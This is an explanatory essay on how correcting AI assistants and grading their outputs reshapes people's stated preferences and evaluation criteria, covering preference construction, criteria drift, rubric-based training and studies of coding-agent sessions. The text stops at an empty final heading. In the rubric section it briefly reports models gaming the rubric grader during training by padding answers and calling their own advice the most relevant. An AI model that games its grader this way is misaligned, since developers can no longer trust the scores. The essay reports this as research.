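# How correcting an AI assistant changes what people say they want

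## Stated preferences, corrections and what would make a specification accurate

An AI assistant's first attempt at a task is often wrong in some respect, and the user corrects it. Developers tend to treat the correction as evidence of what the user wanted all along, and many train later models on it. Psychologists who study choice have been finding reasons to be cautious about this interpretation since the early 1970s. People often work out what they want while someone is asking them, and what they are looking at affects their answer.

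In an invented example, Ines asks an assistant to book a trip from Lisbon to Tallinn for a Thursday morning meeting. She wants the cheapest flight on Wednesday and a hotel under €120 within walking distance of the meeting. The assistant proposes a flight that lands at one in the morning and a €190 hotel out by the airport. Ines never takes flights that land after midnight but forgot to mention it, so she asks for an earlier arrival. The new flights get her there at eight in the evening but leave her 35 minutes to change planes in Frankfurt. She had not thought about connections, but now realises that she would miss the meeting if she missed the second flight, so she asks for at least 90 minutes. The next itinerary fixes the connection but includes another airport hotel, at €185. Ines says she will accept any hotel under €170 with a tram stop nearby, and she takes the €165 room the assistant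 finds.

The booking fully meets her final requirements, but those differ from the ones she started with, and it is hard to say whether they are better.

Ines is the *principal*, the person the assistant acts for and whose instructions it should follow. A *stated preference* is what she says she wants, whether in an instruction, a rating, a critique, an edit or a rule. The *specification* is all the stated preferences the assistant works from at a given time, so hers changed three times in one conversation. A *correction* is any response that tells the assistant its output was wrong. Ines could edit the itinerary herself, criticise it ("the change in Frankfurt is too tight"), reject it without comment, give it one star out of five, or revise her instruction. These responses give the assistant very different amounts of information. An edit supplies an acceptable version, while a critique identifies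 the fault but not how to fix it. After a bare rejection or a low rating, the assistant has to guess whether the flight or the hotel was the problem.

### Preferences that people construct

The simplest explanation of Ines's revisions is that she knew what she wanted and wrote it down badly. This probably happens a lot. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared prompts people wrote to convey their preferences with choices people made, and found that as few as two choices were as predictive as a prompt. They attributed most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Their subjects also misjudged which method worked better, and often picked the less accurate one.

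That account assumes that the principal already has a finished preference and the only problem is eliciting it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of experiments which suggest that people instead form preferences while answering or choosing. Such a *constructed preference* depends on how someone asks the question or presents the options. Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire's view.

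In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) suggest that people construct preferences because their processing capacity is limited. Nobody can keep a ranking of everything, so people put one together with whatever strategy suits the task. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) called this person the "adaptive decision maker". Slovic lists strategies such as starting from a salient number and adjusting it, going by the most important attribute alone, and bringing in a new attribute to bolster an option that already looks good.

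Lichtenstein and Slovic collected much of this research in a 2006 volume, also titled *The Construction of Preference*. One chapter, Weber and Johnson's *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, proposes that people decide what something is worth by asking themselves a series of smaller questions and answering them from memory. The order matters because recalling some things temporarily suppresses others. A homeowner setting a selling price thinks of the house's good points before its faults, while a buyer may start with the faults, so the two value the same house differently. On this view, preferences vary with what people recall, but people don't build them from nothing each time.

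### Two bets in Las Vegas

The classic demonstration is the preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found this among college students. For *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), they took the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino, where 44 people completed 53 games with their own money.

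One pair of bets went as follows. The "P bet" (P for probability) gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The "dollar bet" gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Their average values are

$$\frac{11 \times 12 - 1 \times 24}{12} = 9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2 \times 79 - 10 \times 5}{12} = 9,$$

so over many plays they are worth the same. Players first chose which bet to play. Later they saw each bet alone and named the smallest number of chips for which they would sell it. The rules rewarded honesty here. A spin of the roulette wheel determined the dealer's offer. If the offer matched or beat the player's price, the player sold at the offer, and otherwise the player had to play the bet. Asking too much meant sometimes keeping a bet one would rather have sold.

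Slovic reports that players chose the two bets in this pair about equally often, yet 87% of those who chose the P bet then put a higher price on the dollar bet. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, players chose the P bet 229 times out of 484 and priced the dollar bet higher in 185 of those 229 cases (81%). They made the opposite reversal in only 25 of the 255 cases where they chose the dollar bet, a difference that is hard to explain as carelessness.

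Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that a person pricing a bet starts from the amount to win, 79 chips, and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. Choosing between bets involves no such starting point. The researchers tested this with unfavourable bets, where the natural starting point is the amount to lose and the error should run the other way. As predicted, players who had chosen the dollar bet, with its large possible loss, later priced it as the worse of the two in 85 of 112 cases, which a general preference for high prices would not explain.

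The inconsistency can cost money. Suppose a player will buy or sell the dollar bet for 20 chips and the P bet for 8, but prefers the P bet when choosing between the two. Someone can sell the player the dollar bet for 20 chips, swap the P bet for it, and then buy the P bet back for 8. The player loses 12 chips, and the same trades can be repeated.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments intended to discredit preference reversal, but the effect persisted. Reversals did eventually disappear in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though it is unclear whether such pressure settles a preference or only makes the answers agree. A later study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to overpricing of the high-payoff bet, but Slovic warns that "overpricing" describes only the direction of the mismatch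 and does not mean that the choice is the true preference. Choosing between two itineraries and naming a budget are also different questions, so Ines could answer both sincerely and still contradict herself.

### Where preferences hold still

Slovic's claim that people form preferences on the spot concerns options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. But someone who has drunk black tea every morning for twenty years already has that preference before reading the menu.

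Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, agree with Simonson, another researcher on consumer choice, that the field overstated how much people construct their preferences when they choose. They argue that researchers often designed experiments to bring out construction effects and seldom checked whether the effects lasted. They suggest that people have fairly stable dispositions towards broad qualities such as comfort or speed, and construct preferences mostly when they have to translate a disposition into specific features. For example, a buyer reliably wants a faster computer but decides in the shop how many processor cores that means. They concede that it is hard to test whether a disposition or the setting produced a given choice. Bettman, Luce and Payne replied to Simonson in *Preference construction and preference stability*, arguing that existing research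 already acknowledged stable preferences and that theories of construction are compatible with them. The two sides seem to differ largely in emphasis.

How firm the preference was to begin with seems to matter most. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how choosing an option makes people like it more, and reports that this happens most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Personal commitments and basic values last much longer than momentary wants. Ines's refusal to land after midnight is a settled habit, and she surely had a stable wish to be at the meeting on time. But she had probably never held a view on the 90 minutes or the €170 before the assistant gave her a reason to form one.

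### What a correction can do

Her three messages look alike in the transcript, but different things happened in them. When she asked for an earlier arrival, she *reported a known wish*, a preference she already had but the specification lacked. Her request for a longer connection was a *discovery*, a change in stated preference that adds or sharpens a requirement the person still endorses by a standard independent of the assistant's output. She had never considered connections, and a bad one made her realize that she cared about them.

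When Ines gave up on walking distance, she made an *accommodation*, a change that loosens or rewords a requirement to fit what the assistant produces. Even this label depends on facts missing from the transcript. She was sensibly adapting to what was available if central Tallinn had no rooms under €120 that night, but if the assistant had stopped after searching one booking site, she was adapting to its limited search.

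The €190 and €185 she had just read may have influenced her figure of €170. In *anchoring*, a value or draft that someone sees first pulls their later judgment toward it, even if it carries no information. Weber and Johnson describe an experiment in which students said whether their selling price for a gamble was above or below a price made from the last four digits of their Social Security number. The digits shifted the prices they then named, though the students denied it. The effect occurs only if people use the anchor in a preliminary judgment. Correcting a draft starts with such a judgment, so the draft may anchor the corrections.

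A single message can reflect more than one of these effects. Ines may have discovered that connections matter to her, but picked 90 minutes because she saw 35 on the screen, when an hour would have been enough.

### Accurate compared with what?

Judging whether one specification is more accurate than another requires a benchmark. When preferences are constructed, there may be no complete set of existing preferences to serve as one. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring such preferences to architecture, which builds a set of values, rather than archaeology, which uncovers values already there. Four benchmarks are still available, but they conflict with one another.

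One standard for accuracy is *the choice made after reviewing all options*. Ines would see every flight and hotel for her dates and pick from them, and we would check which version of her specification would have led to that choice. This corrects for anything the assistant failed to show her. The test is practical for hotels but not for essays, because nobody can lay out all the alternatives. Even when people can see every option, they still construct their preferences as they choose. The casino players had both bets in front of them, and their choices still disagreed with the prices they put on the bets.

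*The person's own unassisted work* is the trip Ines would have booked, or the letter she would have written, without an assistant. This benchmark avoids anchoring on a draft, but it also removes the chance to learn from one. Ines might well have bought the 35-minute connection, and her most useful correction would then count as a mistake. The benchmark also doesn't separate what people want from what they have the skill and patience to do.

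An easier test is to ask for *the same judgment again later*. If Ines names €120 again the following week, the €170 was a passing concession. But a person can be consistently wrong, or can remember the previous answer and repeat it. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because she may have learned something in between, or judging outputs may have changed her standards, which researchers call criteria drift. Asking can also change behavior. Weber and Johnson cite research in which a single question about whether people intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months.

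*Endorsement on reflection* means that Ines would stand by the requirement if she had full information, enough time and no pressure. It comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by what someone "really" wants. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that many fields define idealised preferences of this kind and equate respecting them with serving a person's interests. They add that the conditions for proper reflection express a preference about preferences, and that some people feel their true wishes come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. Nobody can observe ideal reflection, either. An interviewer can only ask, and Ines may defend the hotel because she has already paid for it.

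Ines would probably keep the 90-minute connection after reflecting and seeing a full list of flights, but it could easily fail to match her unassisted booking. She might give the same €170 limit a week later purely because she remembers it. So a claim that corrections made a specification more accurate means little without a benchmark. For discovery, that benchmark has to be independent of the assistant's output, which rules out asking Ines again with the same airport hotels on the screen.

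### How feedback trains a model

Corrections can also outlive the conversation, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its basic form, people compare two outputs for the same request and mark the better one. Engineers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a model that scores outputs and then serves to train or steer another model. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring output A to output B depends on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

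$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of one point predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the recorded judgments as closely as possible. The assistant then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. To use corrections in this process, a developer turns them into comparisons in which an edited version beats the draft it replaced and an accepted output beats a rejected one. Ines's last exchange would become a win for the €165 hotel over the €185 one. If the developer stores only that pair and her latest message, the data won't include the €120 limit she began with.

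## How judging an assistant's output changes the standard of judgment

Ines changed what she wanted while planning a single trip. Developers who build products on AI language models usually judge many outputs at once, against criteria they wrote in advance. Having the criteria in writing makes it easier to see when their standard has changed.

Suppose Jonas works for the company behind Ines's assistant and wants to check 100 of its itineraries. He writes down that a good itinerary costs less than the customer's limit and has a hotel within walking distance of the meeting, then starts marking each one good or bad. Number 31 meets both criteria but leaves only 35 minutes to change planes, so he marks it bad and adds a third criterion, a connection of at least an hour. But he graded the first 30 before he thought about connections, and he marked number 12 good even though it had a 40-minute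 change in Madrid. Unless he regrades those 30, his records will mix two standards and won't show where he switched. Regrading is dull and easy to skip, and it may reveal another fault he missed.

### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term *criteria drift* for such shifts in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They noticed the shifts while testing EvalGen, their tool for writing automatic checks on a language model's work. OpenAI's GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as short programs and some as instructions for another language model. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match the grades.

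EvalGen measures the match with two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of the outputs graded bad that the checks also fail. The *false failure rate* is the share of the outputs graded good that the checks fail anyway. It combines them as

$$\text{alignment} = 2 \times \frac{\text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{false failure rate})}{\text{coverage} + (1 - \text{false failure rate})}$$

so a set of checks scores well only if it catches bad outputs and spares good ones. The formula takes the developer's grades as the truth, which is a problem if the developer's standard changes halfway through.

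All nine participants had built language-model products and had answered a Twitter post about validating automatic evaluators. In their task, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, was told to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants thought aloud while using EvalGen for up to 40 minutes, then gave a short interview.

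Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, as Jonas did. The same five reinterpreted their existing criteria to better fit the model's behavior.

The rule about hashtags turned out to be ambiguous. Some outputs contained "#Nike", while others listed "Nike" without the symbol. One participant, P5, wanted neither, but P9 accepted "Nike". P5 could state this preference only after grading several outputs. P7, who had not decided either way, said "I think it's hard to know until you see it." P5's revision made a vague rule more precise, and it was probably a discovery, because P5 could have defended it by citing the purpose of the entity list.

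### When "all" became "most"

P2 and P8 had a criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns (names like "Lisbon", not words like "city"). At first they marked an output bad if even one entity broke the rule. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns.

Loosening the rule to "most" looks like accommodation, though there is a case for calling it a discovery. The model's instructions asked for entities that appear in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia, which has articles on coffee and football. "Proper noun" may have been a rough stand-in for "notable enough for an article", and P2 and P8 may have learned from the outputs that it was too strict. But the obvious fix would then have been a better test, such as whether Wikipedia has an article on the entity. Requiring only most entities to be proper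 nouns lets one in three be anything. The participants had also learned nothing new about tweets or how anyone would use the entities, only that GPT-3.5-Turbo often broke the rule.

Each output got a single grade, so it is unclear whether P2's ideal changed or only the pass mark. P2 may still have thought that every stray common noun was a mistake, but decided that one mistake should not fail the whole output. Shankar and colleagues did not test this. They could have shown P2 two lists written by hand, one with only proper nouns and one with a stray common noun, and asked whether the difference mattered.

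If a user changes the standard but doesn't regrade earlier outputs, the software can pick the wrong check. Suppose P2 graded 20 outputs under "all" and then 20 under "most". In each batch, 12 outputs contain only proper nouns, 4 contain two proper nouns out of three, and 4 contain fewer. P2 marks 8 outputs bad in the first batch and 4 in the second. A check for "all" catches all 12 bad outputs but wrongly fails 4 of the 28 good ones. A check for "most" catches 8 of the 12 and wrongly fails none.

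| Alignment with P2's grades | Without regrading | After regrading the first batch |
|---|---|---|
| Check for "all" | 92% | 86% |
| Check for "most" | 80% | 100% |

Without regrading, EvalGen would keep the check for the rule P2 had abandoned. A reward model trained on the same 40 grades would also be fitted to both standards as if they were one.

P8 handled the shift differently, twice giving a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "good labeling practice, perhaps, but not good for alignment". The grades alone would have made P8's standard look steady. EvalGen let people change old grades, but to add a criterion they had to wait for the checks to finish running and then start the process again.

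### How much nine people can show

In a preprint of the paper, Shankar and colleagues report that eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. The published version says only that the suggestions pleasantly surprised them, which seems wiser. Six participants went straight to GPT-4's list without writing any criteria or grading any outputs, so it is hard to know whether they already wanted what was on the list or got those wishes from it. P7 was at first unhappy to get seven criteria, then deleted some and found that the rest covered everything. This could mean that P7 recognized what they already wanted, or that the list had anchored them.

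Both participants who graded outputs before choosing criteria found it useful. P9 chose to grade first because it seemed to need the least thinking, and then noticed rules that the model's instructions had left out. According to the preprint, people who had not graded first regretted it, though it quotes only P2, who thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

The study shows that criteria drift happens to experienced developers, but not how common it is or how much standards usually change. The participants were volunteers interested in the problem, working on a task that was not their own. The study had no comparison group, and its evidence of drift comes from what participants said and did in one session, with no later test on the same outputs.

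Shankar and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that nobody can completely determine criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants were adapting them to the outputs, and they compare this to courts, where new cases keep unsettling the standard. They may be right, but the 40-minute sessions left little time for repeated rounds. One model doing one task presumably makes a limited number of common mistakes, so people might add fewer criteria after seeing a few hundred outputs. A new model with different faults could then lead them to add more.

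### Concept evolution in labeling

People who label data for machine learning had run into a similar problem a decade earlier. A person's idea of a category, such as spam or travel-related web pages, can change, which can make their labels inconsistent. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) called this change *concept evolution* in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*.

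*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes an experiment in which nine machine-learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, 81.7% of an expert's labels stayed the same and about 37 changed. Careless labeling could account for some of the changes, but careless errors should go in both directions about equally often. For six of the nine experts, a chi-square test of symmetry showed a significant imbalance, which suggests that they had changed what they counted as part of the category.

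The pages had not come from an assistant, so standards can evidently change even when experts are not learning to tolerate a model's habits. However, it is hard to say how much of the change came from the labeling itself and how much from forgetting over the month.

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, *structured labeling*, lets people sort items into named groups within each category. In Amershi's example, someone deciding which pages are about cats can make groups for lions or cat posters. If they first count lions as cats and later decide that only pets qualify, they can relabel every page in the lion group by moving the group to "not cat". An assisted version also recommends groups and shows similar items.

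People revised their labels significantly more often with structured labeling than with the ordinary method, yet they labeled more consistently and preferred it. The extra revisions are the regrading that Jonas would be tempted to skip. But groups help only if they happen to match the reason for the change. If Jonas had sorted his itineraries by city, he would still have to open each one to check the connection. Labels can also be consistent even if the concept behind them got worse along the way.

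When several people label the data, vague guidelines also make the labels inconsistent. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that people interpret incomplete instructions differently, and that screening out poor workers does not solve this. P5 and P9 would have disagreed about "Nike" however carefully they worked. Such disagreements can be useful to whoever writes the labels. Park (2024) tested DynamicLabels, a system that passes crowd workers' annotations and suggested labels to a machine-learning practitioner, who then revises the label set. In a study with 16 participants, this feedback helped practitioners spot weaknesses in their labels. It also gives them a reason to revise that does not come from the model they are testing.

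### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

Asking people for their criteria before they see any outputs, and again afterward, shows more directly how outputs change their standards. *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a small study, came close to this. Six people started with their expectations of a chatbot that takes details from hospital patients, then reviewed 50 exchanges with it. They added criteria when they saw something their list did not cover, and redefined criteria that the examples challenged. They could easily pick out bad outputs but had trouble explaining what was wrong with them. One participant objected to a reply containing "it sucks" but struggled to turn the objection into a rule.

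Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated writing criteria before seeing any answers from revising them afterwards. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services. Each participant read three requests, such as one for dietary advice about Crohn's disease. For each request, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer, then about 15 minutes reading three answers from different language models and revising or adding criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

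Mistakes in the answers prompted some of the later criteria. After reading a weight-loss plan that recommended diets she considered harmful, one dietitian added that an answer should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Another wanted cereals with more than 20% of the daily value of added sugar to be described as "high" rather than "likely high". These are plausible examples of discovery, because the dietitians could use their training to justify the criteria without mentioning the answers.

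Other criteria described things the answers already did. In the first stage, the dietitians had written no criteria about formatting or ease of understanding. In the second, they wrote an average of 1.4 each about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding. One asked for a bulleted list of foods after seeing neatly structured answers. Experts also began asking for encouragement after reading answers with an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues saw criteria converge on the answers in this way among experts, clients and language models. They wondered whether to call it criteria drift or overfitting, the machine-learning term for fitting particular examples so closely that the result fails on new ones.

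The bulleted list does not fit the definition of accommodation because the dietitian added a requirement rather than loosening one. She may have discovered that lists help her patients, or just adopted the first tidy layout she saw. A fair test would be to show her the same advice in well-written paragraphs and ask whether anything was missing.

The experiment also lacked a group that spent the second 15 minutes rereading the request without seeing any answers. People might have thought of some of the late criteria anyway, especially since the researchers had asked them to refine or add to their lists. Still, the pattern supports one of the paper's recommendations, that experts should write criteria before seeing outputs and return later to look for omissions and errors. They can then compare their revisions with the first list. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether either list led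 to better evaluations, and with ten experts and ten clients, they do not claim that their findings apply broadly. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) takes a more quantitative approach, using repeated ratings of control ideas to correct for changes in scientists' standards between two waves.

### Rubrics that grow during training

Unlike the people in that experiment, the language models wrote second-stage criteria that mostly described what was in the answers, and did not address what was missing or wrong. One model wrote a criterion requiring an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how much a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. This difference matters because some developers now use language models to extend the criteria for training other models.

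In this kind of training, the criteria form a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no requirements with weights. A language model acts as grader and decides which ones a response meets, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total weight of the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive weights}}$$

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer padded with an irrelevant fact about calcium carbonate still gets full marks, because the rubric has no negative weight to penalise padding. Models can learn to exploit such gaps during training. Some have started describing their own advice as the most relevant, which often leads the grader to mark it as relevant.

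Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria as these problems appear. At each training step, the software collects responses to the same request from the current model and an earlier version of it. Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares eight pairs of responses and turns differences that the rubric does not cover into new weighted criteria. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are removed. They count towards the score along with the original criteria, and the software uses that score to update the current model.

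The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, in this way. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, its win rate was 55.0%, compared with 46.4% after training on human-written rubrics alone. On new requests with rubrics written by people, its average score rose from 61.0 to 63.2 for general questions and from 39.2 to 41.5 for expert questions. These gains are smaller but more informative, because the test rubrics contained none of the criteria generated by o3-mini. The generated criteria helped the model meet requirements that people had written independently.

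But it is not clear whose standard the longer rubric represents. The annotators wrote their criteria once and did not revise them. The rubric can grow without any person's standard changing, so this is not criteria drift, and the model ends up training on requirements that no principal stated. o3-mini also had instructions to base every new criterion on one of the two responses, not on its own knowledge. If both responses recommend a harmful diet and the rubric does not forbid it, comparing them is unlikely to reveal the problem, though a dietitian could catch it by reading either one.

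Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a proof that assumes a fixed list of true criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. The proof shows that the error in each training update has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so finding one lowers the limit. It does not show that a generated criterion belongs on the true list. If people partly form their criteria while judging, there may not be a complete list to find. A person could approve each addition, but would be in much the same position as the EvalGen participants who started from GPT-4's suggestions.

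Changing a rubric's text may not change how the grader applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 health conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the response unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did in only 16.8% of pairs with the model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA.

The grader's standard can also move while the listed criteria stay the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) covers two causes: a developer switches to another version of the grading model, or makes its general instructions harsher, for instance by telling it to choose the lower score when unsure between two. Scores may then fall even though the assistant's work is no worse. Adding more automatic graders is not a dependable safeguard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models evaluating one another can come to agree while moving away from human judgment,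 and recommends checking them against people's judgments or the results of the task itself.

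## How requirements emerge when people program by correcting

A teacher who keeps marks in a spreadsheet might average four tests by adding the marks and dividing by four. The formula works until a pupil misses a test through illness and the missing mark counts as zero. The teacher now has to decide whether an absence should lower the average, and may never have thought about it until the wrong number appeared.

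Researchers call this *end-user programming*, which means writing programs mainly for one's own use. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) surveys the field. End-user programming includes making spreadsheets, scripts and home automations, and professional programmers do it too when they write a quick script to rename their holiday photos. Professional teams usually make at least some requirements explicit, because they are building software for other people and have to ask what those people want. The teacher is both the user and the builder, so nobody asks about absences. End-user programmers tend to leave their requirements implicit and work them out as they go along.

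An AI assistant can now write the formula, but someone still has to notice the zero.

### Narrowing down programs with examples

Some tools let people skip the instructions. In *programming by example*, the user gives the software a few results and it searches for a program that produces them. Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, does this for text.

Suppose Ines is making name badges for a meeting and wants short names. She types "M. Silva" next to "Maria Silva". At least four simple programs fit that example, but they give different results for longer names.

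| Program | Maria Silva | João Pedro Lima | Rui de Sousa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First initial, then the last word | M. Silva | J. Lima | R. Sousa |
| First initial, then the second word | M. Silva | J. Pedro | R. de |
| First initial, then everything after the first space | M. Silva | J. Pedro Lima | R. de Sousa |
| Initials for every word except the last | M. Silva | J. P. Lima | R. d. Sousa |

The software has to guess, and it fills in "J. Lima". Ines remembers that two people called J. Lima are coming, so she changes it to "J. P. Lima". Only the program that shortens every word except the last still fits. But it produces "R. d. Sousa", which looks wrong to her, so she types "R. de Sousa". None of the four programs fits all three examples, so the software needs another, perhaps one that leaves lower-case words unchanged.

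If $P$ is the set of programs that the software can express, and Ines has given the result $y_i$ for each input $x_i$, the programs still in the running after $n$ examples are

$$P_n = \{\,p \in P : p(x_i) = y_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n\,\}$$

Another example can remove programs from this set but never add any. A counterexample always removes at least the program the software was using, which is why corrections are so informative here. If Ines had typed "A. Costa" next to "Ana Costa", all four programs would have remained.

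This only works if all the examples follow one rule. Suppose Ines had overlooked "J. Lima" because it was far down the list, and the software had taken her silence as approval. Later she changes "T. Alves" to "T. R. Alves" for Tiago Reis Alves. No sensible rule fits both names. The software will either find no rule or find a strange one, like dropping a middle name only when it is "Pedro", which fits everything she has done but isn't what she wants. The EvalGen users whose criteria drifted from "all" to "most" left the same kind of contradiction in their grades.

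The software also stores both kinds of correction in the same way, as a name and a result, even though she arrived at them differently. She has probably known since school how to abbreviate "de Sousa", but she thought about middle initials only when she saw "J. Lima".

With a chat assistant, she could also give the reason. "Keep *de* in full" covers Rui de Sousa and might cover everyone called "da Silva" or "dos Santos". A sentence can rule out far more programs than a single example, but the assistant has to interpret it correctly.

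### Pushback in real coding sessions

Programmers have left some of the largest records of people correcting AI assistants. Some developers publish their chats with coding assistants alongside their code. Several research groups analyzed these chats in 2026.

Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used Cursor or GitHub Copilot, AI assistants that work inside a code editor. Only 5.9% of the messages asked for something new. About 25% asked the assistant to adjust, constrain or refine existing code, and 24% reported that something was broken. The researchers labeled 7.2% *alignment corrections*, meaning the code ran but did not do what the developer meant. A message could have more than one label. Later messages, such as "Nope, still gray," were about half as long as opening ones.

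Tang and colleagues conclude that developers specify tasks gradually, and that their corrections and bug descriptions add constraints nobody had stated before. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often it happens, and their examples are mixed. One developer asked why the assistant was not following a file of preferences, which repeats an existing requirement. Another asked to go back to a particular software library, which reverses an earlier choice.

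*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects sessions with agents that do more on their own between messages, such as running commands and editing several files. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, which make up most of the data, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

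They sort pushback into three types. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the agent. In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work without saying what should replace it. In a failure report, the user says the result does not work.

Work on what users see on screen had one of the highest pushback rates, at 74%. This might be because people often recognize a bad layout only when they see one, and it might also be because agents are worse at judging how a page looks than at checking whether code runs. Some interruptions came before there was any code to look at, since a plan evidently gives people enough to disagree with. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan, although finishing a plan accounts for only 0.1% of all its actions.

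The 45.7% is a rough figure. A language model labeled the messages, and when Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of its labels against those of human experts, it agreed on whether a message was pushback 79% of the time but chose the right category only 67% of the time. The developers also chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

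### Repeating a requirement or adding one

SWE-chat's categories do not show how often pushback adds a requirement and how often it repeats one that the agent ignored. Under the labeling instructions, "I said X not Y" is a correction, though it only repeats a requirement. So is "on second thought, skip the tests", where the user has changed their mind. "Change the button color to blue" is labeled as ordinary progress, even though the user may have decided on blue only after seeing the agent's gray, so the pushback figure also leaves out some new requirements.

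Baumann and colleagues also classified whole sessions by how the user behaved. In the most common type, the user kept a stable goal and made precise corrections to how the agent carried it out. Sessions in which the user changed the goal were rarer, making up 4.6% of those where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the rest. This fits the view of Kivetz and colleagues that people's broad aims are fairly stable and that they construct preferences mostly when they get to the details. But we can't tell from a stable goal whether the developer had the details in mind beforehand.

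Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to an answer in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They combined the April release of SWE-chat with a newer and broader download from the source of the editor chats, for a total of 20,574 sessions, so their study partly re-examines the same evidence. They searched for breakdowns that the developer had visibly objected to, found 16,118, and had a language model label the causes.

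In 36.5% of these episodes, the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received, so the developer was presumably repeating it. In 15.4%, the instruction was ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, and the correction probably filled a gap. For example, a developer who asked for pagination wanted separate pages, but the agent took the request to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. In another 26.9%, the cause was unclear from the log.

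On these figures, repeating a requirement was more than twice as common as adding one, but the ratio is uncertain. Two experts who independently labeled a sample gave identical causes only 65% of the time, and the model matched their agreed answer 72% of the time. The data also include only departures from what the developer had asked for or meant, so they should leave out cases where a developer gets exactly that, looks at it and then wants something else. Even a gap in the instruction is hard to interpret, because the developer may have pictured separate pages all along or may have had nothing in mind until the endless scroll appeared. Tang and colleagues left preferences and values out of their analysis because chat logs cannot reliably show them.

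In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) looked instead at what leads users to make each request. They used language models to extract a user's aims from a recorded session and identify what had to happen before the user raised each one. In 23 of the 58 sessions they replayed with new agents (40%), at least one aim came up only because of something that happened during the session, such as a failing test or a review that suggested another change. They had picked sessions that contained pushback, so the share among ordinary sessions could well be lower. Users may also have already wanted what they asked for before an event prompted the request. For example, a developer who always wants failing tests explained has no reason to say so until a test fails.

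Finer labels would make it possible to count additions and repetitions properly. *Take It From Here* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can take over a half-finished project, breaks conversations into "requirement atoms", single requirements that can change independently, and compares the state of each one before and after a request. Ines's 90-minute connection would be a new atom, the move from €120 to €170 would change an existing one, and a complaint about an ignored budget would change none. Someone would still have to ask Ines why an atom changed.

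### Feedback after a failed run

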